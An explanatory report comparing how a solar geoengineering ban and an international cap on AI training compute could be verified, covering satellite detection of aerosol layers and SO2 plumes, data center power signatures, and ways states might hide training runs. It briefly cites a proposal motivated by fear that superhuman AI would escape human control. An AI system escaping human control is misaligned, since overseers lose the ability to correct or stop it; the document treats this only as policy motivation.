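# Verifying a solar geoengineering ban compared with verifying limits on AI training

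## What each ban would prohibit and what verifying it means

Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to offset some of the warming from greenhouse gases. AI training is the computing process that turns data into an AI system, and the largest training runs use thousands of specialized chips. Many scholars and campaign groups want governments to ban solar geoengineering, and some AI researchers want an international limit on the size of training runs. Either agreement would need verification because the states involved do not trust one another. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties comply, and enforcement is the response if they do not.

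The two activities have little in common physically. Reflective particles in the upper atmosphere drift around the world, and any state with the right instruments can measure them. A training run happens inside a building and produces a computer file.

### Stratospheric aerosol injection

Researchers discuss stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) more than any other form of solar geoengineering. An operator would put reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere, which begins about 10 km up at the poles and 18 km near the equator. The main candidate is sulfur dioxide (SO2), which turns into fine droplets of sulfuric acid. The droplets would reflect about 1% of incoming sunlight, and their effect would last only a year or so after injections stopped, according to *The Politics of Geoengineering Are Getting Stranger*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet.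 An operator would therefore have to keep injecting to sustain the cooling.

Part of the evidence that SAI would cool the planet comes from volcanoes. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo lowered global temperatures by roughly 0.5°C for about two years, as Hester and Segall note in the white paper *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (2026). Lazard (2026), in the essay collection *Planetary Power*, reports that SAI could start to lower the average global temperature within months. The cooling would be uneven and rainfall would shift, in ways that climate models cannot confidently project for particular regions. These changes would also affect states that had no part in the decision.

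Researchers measure the size of an injection program in teragrams of sulfur per year (Tg S per year). A teragram is a million tonnes, and one Tg of sulfur makes about 2 Tg of SO2. They measure the program's effect as radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square meter (W/m²). Forcing that cools the Earth is negative, though writers often drop the minus sign.

Nobody is running such a program. CFG's *Does international law prevent SAI deployment?*, a factsheet for European policymakers, estimates that developing a fleet for continuous large-scale deployment would take 10 to 20 years and that operations would cost €10–20 billion a year. Existing aircraft designs could support a small program at lower altitudes near the poles within a few years, but it would have little effect on global temperature. The closest existing effort is by Make Sunsets, a two-person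 American company that releases weather balloons carrying from a few hundred grams to a kilogram or two of SO2. Legal Planet estimates that these quantities would have to grow about a billionfold to matter to the climate. Cloud seeding, which farmers and state governments have used for decades to bring on rain, differs in that it takes place lower in the atmosphere and has local, short-lived effects.

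### Large AI training runs

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, with hundreds of billions or even trillions of them in the largest systems. Training is the automated process that adjusts these weights a little at a time, as the model processes enormous quantities of data, until its outputs are good enough. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The same chips can do both. Anyone who obtains the file of weights and has enough chips can run the model.

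The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, and analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" to add up mixed stocks. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That would take one H100 about 127 years at its peak, or ten thousand H100s about nine days at half their peak.

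This need for so much hardware is why proposals to limit AI focus on computing power, or "compute". Developers can easily copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship, house and supply with electricity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, adds that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and that the compute used in frontier training runs has doubled about every six months for a decade.

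### The legal position on solar geoengineering

No treaty in force specifically prohibits SAI. The nearest thing to a global ban is a 2010 decision by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity. In paragraph 8(w), reproduced in the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, they asked governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until it has an adequate scientific basis and its risks have been properly considered, with an exception for small-scale research. The parties have reaffirmed the paragraph several times, most recently in 2024, when they urged one another to implement it.

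Sources disagree about how much force this decision has. ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024), by a campaign organization that opposes geoengineering, treats it as a moratorium that countries could violate. CFG notes that such decisions are not legally binding and that the United States never joined the Convention. The text favors CFG's reading, since in 2010 the parties only "invited" governments to "consider the guidance", according to their national circumstances and priorities. The parties later invited one another to report what they had done about it, and the Convention's secretariat wrote to them in 2013 and again in 2015, but only Estonia, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Bolivia answered.

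Other related treaties do not amount to a ban on SAI. The Environmental Modification Convention, which has 78 parties, forbids changing the environment as a hostile act, so it would not cover an SAI program that its operator presented as climate protection. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has universal membership and a procedure for adding substances, but SO2 is not on its list. States may close their own airspace to foreign aircraft, but more than half of the Earth's surface lies outside any state's airspace, and the particles would cross borders anyway.

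Those who want a real prohibition have a proposal. In 2022 Biermann, Oomen and colleagues, in *Solar geoengineering*, called for an International Non-Use Agreement under which states would

- stop their funding agencies from supporting the technology,
- ban outdoor experiments on their territory,
- refuse patents on it,
- decline to deploy it even if others develop it, and
- oppose it as a policy option in international bodies.

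The agreement would bind only the states that signed. Gupta, Biermann and colleagues report in *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering* that more than 490 academics and 1,900 civil society organizations supported the call by 2024. None of the five commitments concerns monitoring. Most of them cover administrative decisions, such as awarding grants and patents, which outsiders can check in an open government's public records, but a secret program would leave no such records.

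Existing bans are mainly in American states. Tennessee enacted one in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Hester and Segall count 133 bills in 38 states since 2023 against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both, nearly all of which failed. In the 2026 sessions, one of 70 bills became law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*. Some supporters of these bills wrongly believe that aircraft condensation trails are secret chemical spraying. On October 20, 2026, a borough in Alaska required permits for climate intervention and weather modification rather than banning them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026).

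### The legal position on AI training

No treaty limits AI training, nor is there a non-binding decision comparable to the 2010 decision on geoengineering. There are only proposals, the most detailed of which is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues fear that AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task would escape human control and could cause human extinction, and they want to postpone it until developers can build it safely. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for smaller runs within a set range, and restrict research that would make the limit easier to evade. To verify compliance, the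 coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, gather large clusters of them into monitored facilities and monitor how they are used. The paper includes a full draft text of the agreement and acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Pressure for international action has grown since. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Such oversight need not include a cap on training, and domestic laws usually don't include one either. A typical example is the Illinois law of July 2026, which requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and undergo independent audits every year (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs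 AI bill into law*, 2026).

There is a widely endorsed norm against solar geoengineering but almost no system for checking compliance. No such norm exists for limiting AI training, although there is a fairly complete design for a system to verify limits.

### The tasks of a verification regime

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists three uses of verification: detecting breaches, deterring them, and letting honest parties show that they are honest. A regime has to perform five tasks to serve any of these uses, and a failure in one can undermine the others.

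Negotiators have to define a breach so that evidence can show whether one has occurred. Tennessee's law covers releases made "with the express purpose" of affecting temperature, weather or sunlight, but instruments can't measure purpose. The 2010 decision refers to technologies that reduce sunlight "on a large scale", without giving a figure. A limit in FLOP is much more precise, but it is a proxy for people's actual concern, what the trained model can do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. They also expect algorithms to make better use of the same compute each year, so a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable models.

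**Detecting the banned activity** requires someone to monitor for it, with instruments or inspectors good enough to see it. CFG finds that no international monitoring system is in place for SAI. For AI, the main difficulty is hidden compute, meaning AI chips in use that nobody has declared to the verifying body.

Verifying either ban means distinguishing the prohibited activity from things that resemble it. Volcanoes also put sulfur into the stratosphere, and a data center that serves a popular chatbot uses the same chips as one that trains its successor.

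**Attribution** means establishing who violated the ban. Winds carry particles far from the aircraft that released them, so a state could measure a new haze without knowing who caused it. A data center has an address and an owner, although the customer renting its chips may be in another country.

**Verification has to do all of this in time to prevent harm.** The tolerable delay depends on how quickly the activity becomes dangerous and whether it can still be reversed. Particles fall out of the stratosphere, but a finished model can be copied, which makes it harder to reverse.

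A state can do this work without an international body by using national technical means, which are satellites and other remote sensors that it operates without the consent of the state it is watching. Several arms control treaties forbid the parties to interfere with these sensors. For aerosols, a satellite can use solar occultation, which measures how much the particles dim the sun as it rises or sets behind the edge of the atmosphere. For data centers, states would rely mostly on imagery of buildings, cooling equipment and power lines.

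### Detection thresholds and margins

Under Florida's ban, public airports had to file monthly reports on aircraft that might carry weather-modification equipment, and the state opened a website where citizens could report suspicious activity in the sky. This reporting system has documented no violations. Hester and Segall explain this by the fact that the banned activity had never occurred in Florida, and they are surely right. But a system that could not recognize a violation would also have documented none, so a clean record is useful evidence only if one knows how large a violation the system would have caught.

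That quantity is the detection threshold: the smallest activity that a given monitoring system would reliably notice within a stated time. It becomes informative when set against the smallest activity that would do harm. The detection margin is the second figure divided by the first:

detection margin = smallest harmful activity ÷ smallest detectable activity

Suppose two towns share a lake and agree not to pump water from it. Fish begin to die if anyone removes 100 truckloads a month, and a gauge on the shore reliably detects a loss of 20 truckloads within the month. The margin is 100 ÷ 20 = 5, so the gauge would detect pumping well below the level that kills fish. With a cruder gauge that registers only losses of 200 truckloads or more, the margin falls to 0.5, and the towns would see dead fish before the gauge showed a loss. Monitoring gives warning before a violation is big enough to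 do harm only if the margin is above 1.

Now suppose the lake loses 15 truckloads of water to evaporation in a dry month. If the towns set the alarm at 10 truckloads, the margin looks better, at 10, but every dry month sets off a false alarm and the towns accuse an innocent neighbor. Setting any detection threshold therefore requires judging how many false alarms the parties will tolerate, which in an agreement between rival powers is probably very few.

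Both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction can be uncertain. For SAI, physics constrains them fairly well, though people may disagree about how much cooling counts as harm. For AI training, the numerator is partly guesswork, for the reason Scher and colleagues give, and it shrinks as algorithms improve. The margin also leaves out attribution, because detecting a banned activity doesn't identify who carried it out.

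A wide margin would remove one good reason for refusing a ban, the fear that others will cheat unseen, but states have other reasons. According to Biermann and colleagues, the United States, Brazil and Saudi Arabia blocked a UN proposal in 2019 merely to assess geoengineering. Lazard counts two draft resolutions at the UN Environment Assembly, neither of which was adopted. Poor measurement was hardly the obstacle in these cases. CFG doubts that any regime could prevent a state from acting alone unless the major powers saw mutual restraint as in their own interest. With AI, measurement itself can put governments off, because data on the location and number of a country's chips may reveal strategic secrets.

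## What aerosol injection and AI training each reveal to outsiders

The smallest violation outsiders can detect depends first on what they can measure. SAI creates a layer of droplets in the stratosphere, which the operator wants because it cools the planet. Training an AI produces waste heat that the developer pays to remove.

### From sulfur dioxide to cooling

In most proposals, aircraft would release SO2 16 to 25 km up, according to *State of Approach*, an overview by the nonprofit Ocean Visions. Particles released higher stay up longer but are technically harder to deliver.

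Sulfur dioxide provides little cooling until it turns into sulfuric acid droplets. *Solar Radiation Modification*, a 2025 Royal Society briefing, estimates that this takes about a month. Niemeier and Timmreck (2015) simulated how the droplets form in *What is the limit of climate engineering by stratospheric injection of SO2?* Some acid molecules cluster into new droplets a few billionths of a meter across, more acid condenses on these, and droplets that collide merge. A continuing program keeps adding tiny droplets to a layer that already contains large ones, and tiny droplets merge especially readily with large ones. As droplets grow, they scatter sunlight less effectively and fall sooner, so each additional tonne cools less. In the model, injecting 2 million tonnes of sulfur per year produced a forcing of 0.5 W/m², 10 million tonnes produced 2 W/m², and 100 million tonnes produced only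 8.5 W/m².

Wind carries the droplets around the globe within weeks to a few months but moves them north and south more slowly, by roughly 1,000 km in a month, according to *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026). (Three of the paper's four authors work for Stardust, a company that researches stratospheric aerosol injection, and the fourth advises the company.) The droplets cover the hemisphere where they are released in a few months, but they seldom spread far into the other one unless they are released near the equator.

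The Royal Society gives the droplets a typical lifetime of about a year. This means that a year after the last injection about 37% of them would remain, and after three years less than 5%. While injections continue, the layer grows until losses match supply:

amount aloft = amount injected per year × average stay in years

In Niemeier and Timmreck's model, injecting 10 Tg of sulfur per year kept about 6.4 Tg aloft. The droplets grew so large that the sulfur stayed up for only about eight months on average.

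Finally, the droplets scatter some sunlight back to space. They also absorb some of the infrared radiation rising from below, which cancels part of the cooling. *Investigating the ability of satellite occultation instruments to monitor possible geoengineering experiments* (Lange, Niemeier and colleagues, 2025) puts the net forcing at about 0.3 W/m² for 1 Tg S per year and 0.6 W/m² for 2 Tg, slightly above the earlier paper's figure. The carbon dioxide that people have added since pre-industrial times exerts a forcing of about 2.3 W/m² in the other direction. Lange and colleagues consider programs of 1 or 2 Tg too small to affect the climate significantly. Cooling the Earth's surface by 1°C would take 4 to 8 Tg S per year, depending on the model.

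### From electricity to a trained model

Nvidia rates its H100 chip at 700 W. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that H100s on a research supercomputer drew 696 W under a stress test and 72.5 W when idle. A hundred thousand of them would therefore draw 70 MW at full load, but a data center also has to power ordinary processors, storage, network switches and cooling. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, the Meta engineers Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 150 MW data center could hold about 108,000 H100s, or 139 MW per 100,000. Since designs vary, 130 to 150 MW is a reasonable range, about as much as 140,000 American homes use.

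Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat, which fans, chillers or cooling towers have to remove from the building.

The chips also exchange data through cables inside the facility, where outsiders cannot observe it. Usually, each chip calculates how the weights should change from its share of the training data, then all the chips pause to combine their results before the next step. Their power use falls steeply during the pause. A run on 50,000 chips might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, according to the Stanford engineers Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates that the swing for 100,000 H100s is about 67 MW and repeats every one to ten seconds.

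Training produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with access can copy the file or send it abroad, and once encrypted it looks like any other data. This is why Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, see promise in using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data center and monitoring that data center closely.

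### Cause and by-product

Yahav and colleagues describe SAI as a chain that runs from injection to the particles aloft, the forcing, the climate's response and the effects on people. Outsiders can measure the particles, and all of the cooling depends on them. They can calculate the forcing from the layer's mass, height, latitude and droplet sizes, using the physics of light. This works better than measuring the drop in sunlight directly, because a change of 0.1 to 1 W/m² is hard to detect in a flow of 100 to 250 W/m² that already varies. Estimates of the later links depend increasingly on climate models, which states could dispute indefinitely.

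An operator can disguise the aircraft and buy the sulfur through front companies, but cannot hide the layer without giving up the cooling. Changing the material would not help, because any particle that reflects sunlight also dims the sun, and solar occultation would detect the dimming. Yahav and colleagues contrast this with nuclear inspections, which have typically failed when a state denied inspectors access to a suspect site. No state can close off the stratosphere. Stardust has a commercial interest in showing that governments could monitor SAI, but this point is basic physics, and it helps those verifying a ban as much as those supervising a program.

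The signal also comes early. In the simulation by Lange and colleagues, the layer reached its full size after two years. Temperature responds more slowly because the oceans take a long time to adjust. Only about half of the eventual change comes within ten years.

Nobody can train a large AI model without using electricity and giving off heat, so power use is worth monitoring. But the heat contributes nothing to the model, and its amount is a poor guide to what the developer gets out of the run. Each generation of chips does more computing per megawatt, whereas a given injection of sulfur will cool the planet about as much ten years from now as it would today. Ardestani and colleagues calculate that the 150 MW needed to run 108,000 H100s can instead run 86,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which together train models 1.9 times as fast, and an outsider who measured only power would not detect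 the difference.

Outsiders also can't tell from the amount of power what the chips are doing, because Meta's cluster can be used for either training or inference. Once a training run ends, the developer can switch the chips off and keep the model, whereas an SAI operator who stops injecting soon loses the cooling.

The most promising way to tell training from other work by its electricity use is to look for its rhythm of computing and pausing. An ordinary cloud data center handles millions of small, unrelated jobs, so its total load changes over minutes or hours. According to Jensen and colleagues, a large training cluster can shed 80–95% of its load in a fraction of a second, and again a few seconds later. Someone with local grid measurements might well recognize this pattern.

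The pattern is the most telling part of the signal, but it is not unique to training, and a developer can easily remove it and still get the same model. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) attributes rapid, correlated fluctuations to coordinated inference as well as training. Operators also have an innocent reason to smooth the load, because such swings can damage generators and transformers. Meta's engineers wrote software that makes the chips do meaningless calculations during the pauses. On a very large training cluster, it eliminated the pulses, slowed the work by less than 3%, and took a single setting to switch on. Jensen and colleagues get a similar result with batteries and electrical filters, without changing the training software. Scher and Thiergart, who assume that the cheater is a well-resourced state, conclude that classifying a chip's work by its power use is "likely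 difficult", though temporary access to the code would help.

### Very small and regional injections

A small aerosol layer can go unnoticed, even though the layer itself causes the cooling. In the simulation by Lange and colleagues, even a program of 1 Tg S per year was indistinguishable from natural variation in its first month. Make Sunsets' balloon releases are far too small for satellites to detect, but they are also far too small to affect the climate, because a smaller layer is both harder to detect and less able to cool.

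Being able to monitor the stratosphere is reassuring only if the purpose of a ban is to prevent cooling. The proposed Non-Use Agreement would also prohibit outdoor experiments, and monitoring would be little help there because an experiment can be scientifically useful without producing a measurable aerosol layer. Verifiers would have to look for the aircraft, equipment and people involved, just as they would have to look for the equipment and people behind AI training.

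The argument is harder to make for a regional program. An operator who wanted mainly to cool the Arctic could inject at only 12 or 13 km, by Ocean Visions' figures. The particles would stay mostly in one hemisphere, and global averages would understate their effect. Suppose a layer exerts a forcing of 3 W/m² over a tenth of the Earth's surface and none elsewhere. The global average would be 0.3 W/m², the same as for a program of 1 Tg S per year that Lange and colleagues consider climatically insignificant, but the effect on people living under the layer would be significant.

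To cool a single region with aerosols, an operator would have to put particles above it, so the layer would be thick there. An instrument that observed those latitudes in the right season would detect a stronger signal than if the same quantity of particles were spread around the world. But a monitoring system with gaps in its coverage, or one that reported only global averages, might miss the program.

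### Very large data centers

The largest AI data centers are easy for outsiders to see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presents a public database of 13 American sites, which together held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, about 15% of the world's total at the time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates each site's capacity by measuring its cooling equipment in satellite and aerial images and checks the result against permits and company statements. The leading sites had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024, and Epoch AI forecast 1.4 million for the largest site of 2026. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) gives a range of 300 MW to 10 GW for AI training campuses, with some 2 GW facilities already partly in operation.

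Outsiders also get plenty of notice of such a site, because those in Epoch AI's database take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. An AI project at this scale is much easier to spot than a small injection program, and spotting it doesn't require a specialized instrument in orbit.

Outsiders can see computing capacity, though. A hundred thousand H100s working at half their peak speed would pass Scher and colleagues' proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours. From outside, that training run could look like any other six hours of heavy use. The equivalent for SAI would be a photograph of tanker aircraft on a runway, which would be valuable but would not show whether they had released anything.

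Developers also have some choice over the size of their sites. Companies build enormous ones because this is convenient and, so far, legal, and many announce their plans. A state trying to break an agreement could spread its chips over many smaller buildings, since better distributed training methods increasingly allow separate data centers to work as one. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect more from tracking the chips themselves than from searching for secret data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment of satellite, aerial and infrared images, especially if inspectors can visit suspect sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten write in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that satellites may miss facilities below about 10 MW. A developer who splits up a cluster to stay below that level gives up some speed and convenience but can still train the model.

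## The smallest aerosol release that outsiders can detect

The smallest aerosol release that outsiders could detect ranges from a few tonnes of SO2 to a million tonnes or more, depending on what they look for. An instrument that detects SO2 can find the fresh gas in plumes downwind of the aircraft. Once the gas has turned into droplets and spread, outsiders have to detect a thickening of the whole aerosol layer. A balloon or research aircraft can sample the air at either stage, but only along its own flight path. Outsiders can also look for the aircraft that carry the sulfur rather than for the sulfur itself.

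Nobody has yet worked out the smallest detectable release for every place and season. Reflective, a nonprofit that supports SAI research, lists this threshold in its research roadmap as a result that future modeling should deliver. Each existing study tests one or two program sizes with one kind of instrument.

### The dimming of sunlight by the layer

SAGE III, an instrument on the International Space Station, measures stratospheric aerosol by solar occultation. It records about 15 sunrises and 15 sunsets a day, at latitudes between 70°S and 70°N. The method is sensitive because the sunlight it measures crosses the atmosphere sideways. A ray that grazes the bottom of a layer 5 km thick travels through about 500 km of it. A layer that would dim a vertical beam by 1% therefore dims the grazing ray by more than 60%.

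Lange and colleagues tested whether such an instrument could detect a small SAI program by simulating both the program and the measurement. They ran a climate model in which an operator continuously released 1 or 2 Tg S per year, as SO2, at about 19 km over one spot on the equator for 15 years. They then calculated how much sunlight would reach an orbiting instrument through the resulting layer. From that light, they estimated the amount of aerosol at each height, as an analyst with real data would have to do, and compared the result with an undisturbed stratosphere.

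An analyst can get this backward step wrong, because ozone also absorbs sunlight and the air itself scatters it. Lange and colleagues assumed errors of 2% in the amount of ozone, 2°C in temperature, 2% in air pressure and 100 m in the height at which the instrument was pointing. They added the instrument's random noise and combined everything in the usual way for errors that are independent of one another:

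total error = √(ozone² + temperature² + pressure² + pointing² + noise²)

For the 1 Tg program, the total error at the injection height ranged from 3% to 10% across latitudes in January. It reached 47% at 85°S in July, but SAGE III does not observe that far south. The instrument's actual uncertainty at a similar height averaged 5.7% from 2017 to 2019, so these assumptions seem realistic. Once the layer reached full size, the extra aerosol from both programs exceeded the error at every latitude examined, in both January and July.

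The amount of aerosol in the stratosphere varies naturally, so an analyst with a perfect measurement of a thicker layer still wouldn't know whether anyone had caused it. Lange and colleagues estimated this variation from satellite measurements made between 2002 and 2004. They counted a program as detectable only if it pushed the layer's optical depth, a measure of how much light the layer removes from a vertical beam, more than two standard deviations from its natural average. Two standard deviations came to roughly 0.001. With either program at full size, the optical depth was on the order of 0.01, well outside the natural range.

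In the first month of the 1 Tg program, the extra aerosol near the equator exceeded the instrument's measurement error but stayed within the range of natural variation. By then the operator would have released about 170,000 tonnes of SO2, most of which had not yet turned into droplets. A more precise instrument of the same kind would not have helped. Outsiders would have had to wait for the aerosol layer to grow, or measure something that varies less in nature.

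Two standard deviations is also a lenient threshold for accusing a state of breaking an agreement. If natural variation follows a bell curve, about one undisturbed reading in 44 lies that far above the average. An inspectorate that checked 12 latitude bands every month would make 144 comparisons a year and could expect about three false alarms, although neighboring readings would tend to be high or low together. It would probably want a stricter threshold, and a program of 1 Tg S per year at full size appears large enough to be detected even then.

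The stratosphere was unusually quiet from 2002 to 2004, without the eruptions and wildfire smoke that have disturbed it since. In a more typical period, the natural range would be wider and the detection threshold higher.

Lange and colleagues tested no program smaller than 1 Tg S per year, so that figure is not a measured limit of what solar occultation can detect, although other researchers sometimes treat it as one. The signal at full size was several times larger than the natural range. If it shrank in proportion to the injections, the limit in quiet years would be perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 Tg S per year. This is an extrapolation, and in disturbed years the limit could easily be 1 Tg S per year or more.

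Even if outsiders can detect only releases of 1 Tg or more, a cautious figure, they would have early warning of a large program. Cooling the planet by 1°C would take 4 to 8 Tg S per year, so a ban meant to prevent that much cooling has a detection margin of at least 4 to 8 times. The margin would be smaller for a state that objected to a quarter of a degree.

### Particles other than sulfate

Instead of SO2, an operator might inject solid particles such as alumina (aluminum oxide) or calcite (the mineral in chalk). Both scatter sunlight more efficiently than sulfuric acid and absorb less of the infrared radiation that warms the stratosphere. They would leave no SO2 plume, so inspectors would have to rely on other methods, such as solar occultation.

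Lange, Dykema and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability of solid particle injections into the stratosphere with satellite solar occultation*, tested this with a similar chain of simulations. They modeled an injection of 5 Tg of particles per year at about 20 km, spread evenly through the tropics. The particles had a radius of 240 nanometers, close to the best size for reflecting sunlight. At full size, the layer's optical depth peaked at about 0.036 for alumina and 0.044 for calcite, compared with less than 0.010 for the undisturbed stratosphere. Both signals clearly exceeded the measurement error and the natural variation.

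The result is convincing for a program of that size, but it does not establish the smallest detectable release. Filip Vanhellemont, one of two reviewers of the preprint of *Detectability of solid particle injections into the stratosphere with satellite solar occultation*, asked where the 5 Tg figure came from, since the whole conclusion depended on it. The other reviewer, who was anonymous, asked for the lowest injection rate that could be detected and the most instrument noise that would still allow detection. This reviewer also objected that the preprint measured natural variation only in quiet years, from 2000 to 2004.

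Based on the preprint's figures, outsiders could probably detect releases well below 5 Tg per year. Alumina raised the peak optical depth by at least 0.026, or about 0.005 for each Tg injected per year. If the effect scales in proportion, 1 Tg of alumina per year would still produce several times the roughly 0.001 that marked the natural range in the 2025 study. However, the chemistry of these particles in the stratosphere is uncertain, and no operator has released enough of them there to allow a check.

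Solar occultation also has an upper limit, because a very thick aerosol layer lets so little sunlight through sideways that the instrument has nothing to measure. *Investigating the zero transmission problem in satellite solar occultation measurements* (Lange, Niemeier and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for high rates of sulfur injection. The limit would not help a cheater much. After the eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which released 15 to 20 million tonnes of SO2, the satellite instrument of the time could still measure the layer above about 24 km, and the loss of signal lower down would itself have been a sign of a very large release.

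### The fresh plume of sulfur dioxide

Outsiders can look for the SO2 gas instead of waiting for an aerosol layer to form. Several satellites already map SO2 pollution. TROPOMI, a European instrument that covers almost the whole Earth every day, measures how much reflected sunlight the SO2 has absorbed at certain ultraviolet wavelengths.

Software can now search these images without much human help. In *Towards automated near-real-time global monitoring of atmospheric SO2 plumes from satellite data*, Finch and Palmer (2025) trained an image-recognition model to outline plumes in TROPOMI data. It found 53,993 plumes between 2019 and 2024, or about 25 a day. It found the most in 2019, when two volcanoes, Raikoke and Ulawun, put large amounts of SO2 into the stratosphere. Power plants and smelters produce plumes too, so an inspectorate would have to distinguish an illicit injection from many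 ordinary plumes. A plume over open ocean, far from any volcano or factory, would be suspicious.

Instruments that look straight down measure height poorly, so they have trouble distinguishing an SO2 plume at 3 km, which is pollution, from one at 20 km, which may be a violation. In *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding to observe stratospheric aerosol*, Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues (2026) studied CAIRT, a satellite proposed to the European Space Agency that would measure height better. Like SAGE III, it would look sideways through the edge of the atmosphere, but it would measure infrared radiation emitted by the air itself and so would not need sunlight. SO2 and sulfuric acid droplets both emit at characteristic wavelengths, so the instrument could distinguish them from other gases and particles.

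CAIRT could measure continuously because it would not need a sunrise or sunset. It is designed to take a profile about every 50 km along the satellite's track, and Sellitto and colleagues simulated five positions across the track. At 15 orbits a day, that is roughly 60,000 profiles daily, compared with about 30 from SAGE III. SAGE III would almost certainly miss a small plume, but the plume would probably lie in CAIRT's path within a few days.

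How small a plume it could detect follows from its expected error, which is about 0.2 molecules of SO2 per billion molecules of air. The instrument would blur together everything within a block of air roughly 100 km square and 3 km deep. At a height of 25 km such a block weighs about 1.2 billion tonnes. Since an SO2 molecule weighs 2.2 times as much as an average molecule of air, the error corresponds to

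0.2 × 10⁻⁹ × 2.2 × 1.2 × 10⁹ tonnes ≈ 0.5 tonnes of SO2

A tonne or two of SO2 within one block would therefore stand out, but the same amount scattered over ten blocks would not.

Sellitto and colleagues tested the design on a simulated SAI program that started with very small releases in 2034. By the end of that February, the operator had released less than 200 tonnes of SO2 in total. On one stretch of one orbit, the simulated instrument passed over 3.4 tonnes of this SO2 north of the equator, which it measured as 3.1 tonnes, and 0.5 tonnes south of the equator, which it measured as 0.4 tonnes. They conclude that CAIRT could detect releases of a few to some tens of tonnes within hours to a few days, and measure their size, position and height.

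The simulation supports this conclusion only in part. The 3.1 tonnes were the part of a larger, spreading cloud that lay below one orbit, so the result doesn't show that the satellite could detect a single release of 3 tonnes. The simulation also used monthly averages and didn't follow a plume hour by hour, so the claim of detection within hours or days is based on how often the satellite would pass. A reviewer of the preprint also pointed out that the simulated measurements showed SO2 in some places where the model had none, with about the same strength as the real signal in the south. The threshold for a confident accusation is therefore probably tens of tonnes rather than a few.

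CAIRT will not fly in its present form, because the European Space Agency chose another of the four candidates for its Earth Explorer 11 mission. Sellitto and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final version on October 12, 2026, write in the abstract that the capability is neither available now nor foreseen in the near future.

The same reviewer asked why anyone should want to detect releases too small to affect the climate, when existing satellites would detect a program long before it grew large enough to do so. This is a good objection if the purpose of a ban is to prevent cooling. In the simulated program, injections start at less than 0.1 million tonnes of SO2 per year and reach a few million in the 2040s, so outsiders with ordinary instruments would have years to notice it. CAIRT's sensitivity would matter if the ban also covered outdoor experiments, which Sellitto and colleagues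 put at anything from a few kilograms to some tens of tonnes. Even then, CAIRT could detect only the largest experiments, and one of Make Sunsets' balloons carries perhaps a thousandth of the smallest amount it could detect.

### Sampling from balloons and aircraft

Scientists also sample the stratosphere with instruments on balloons and high-flying aircraft that count particles and analyze their composition. Whether these instruments detect a release depends on the concentration of particles where they sample, so the method has no fixed threshold in tonnes. An instrument could detect a single small release from inside the fresh plume but would miss it from a few kilometers to one side.

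The difficulty is getting an instrument to the plume. A plume 100 km square covers about one part in 50,000 of the Earth's surface, so a balloon launched at random would be very unlikely to fly through it. Once the wind has spread the particles around the globe, any flight at the right height and latitude will encounter some, but a small release will by then be too dilute to distinguish from the natural background. Sellitto and colleagues therefore conclude that sampling cannot provide the combination of precision and coverage needed to monitor early SAI attempts.

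Sampling is more useful when something else has already raised suspicion. After the Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai volcano released just under a million tonnes of SO2 and a great deal of water in 2022, scientists organized a joint campaign to measure the cloud. Reflective wants more such campaigns after smaller eruptions, but notes that nobody has settled how large an eruption must be to justify the cost. An inspectorate would have to set a similar threshold for suspicious plumes. Its response time would depend mostly on whether it kept aircraft, balloons and crews ready, and a plume from a one-off experiment could be gone before they arrived.

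### Programs large enough to affect other states

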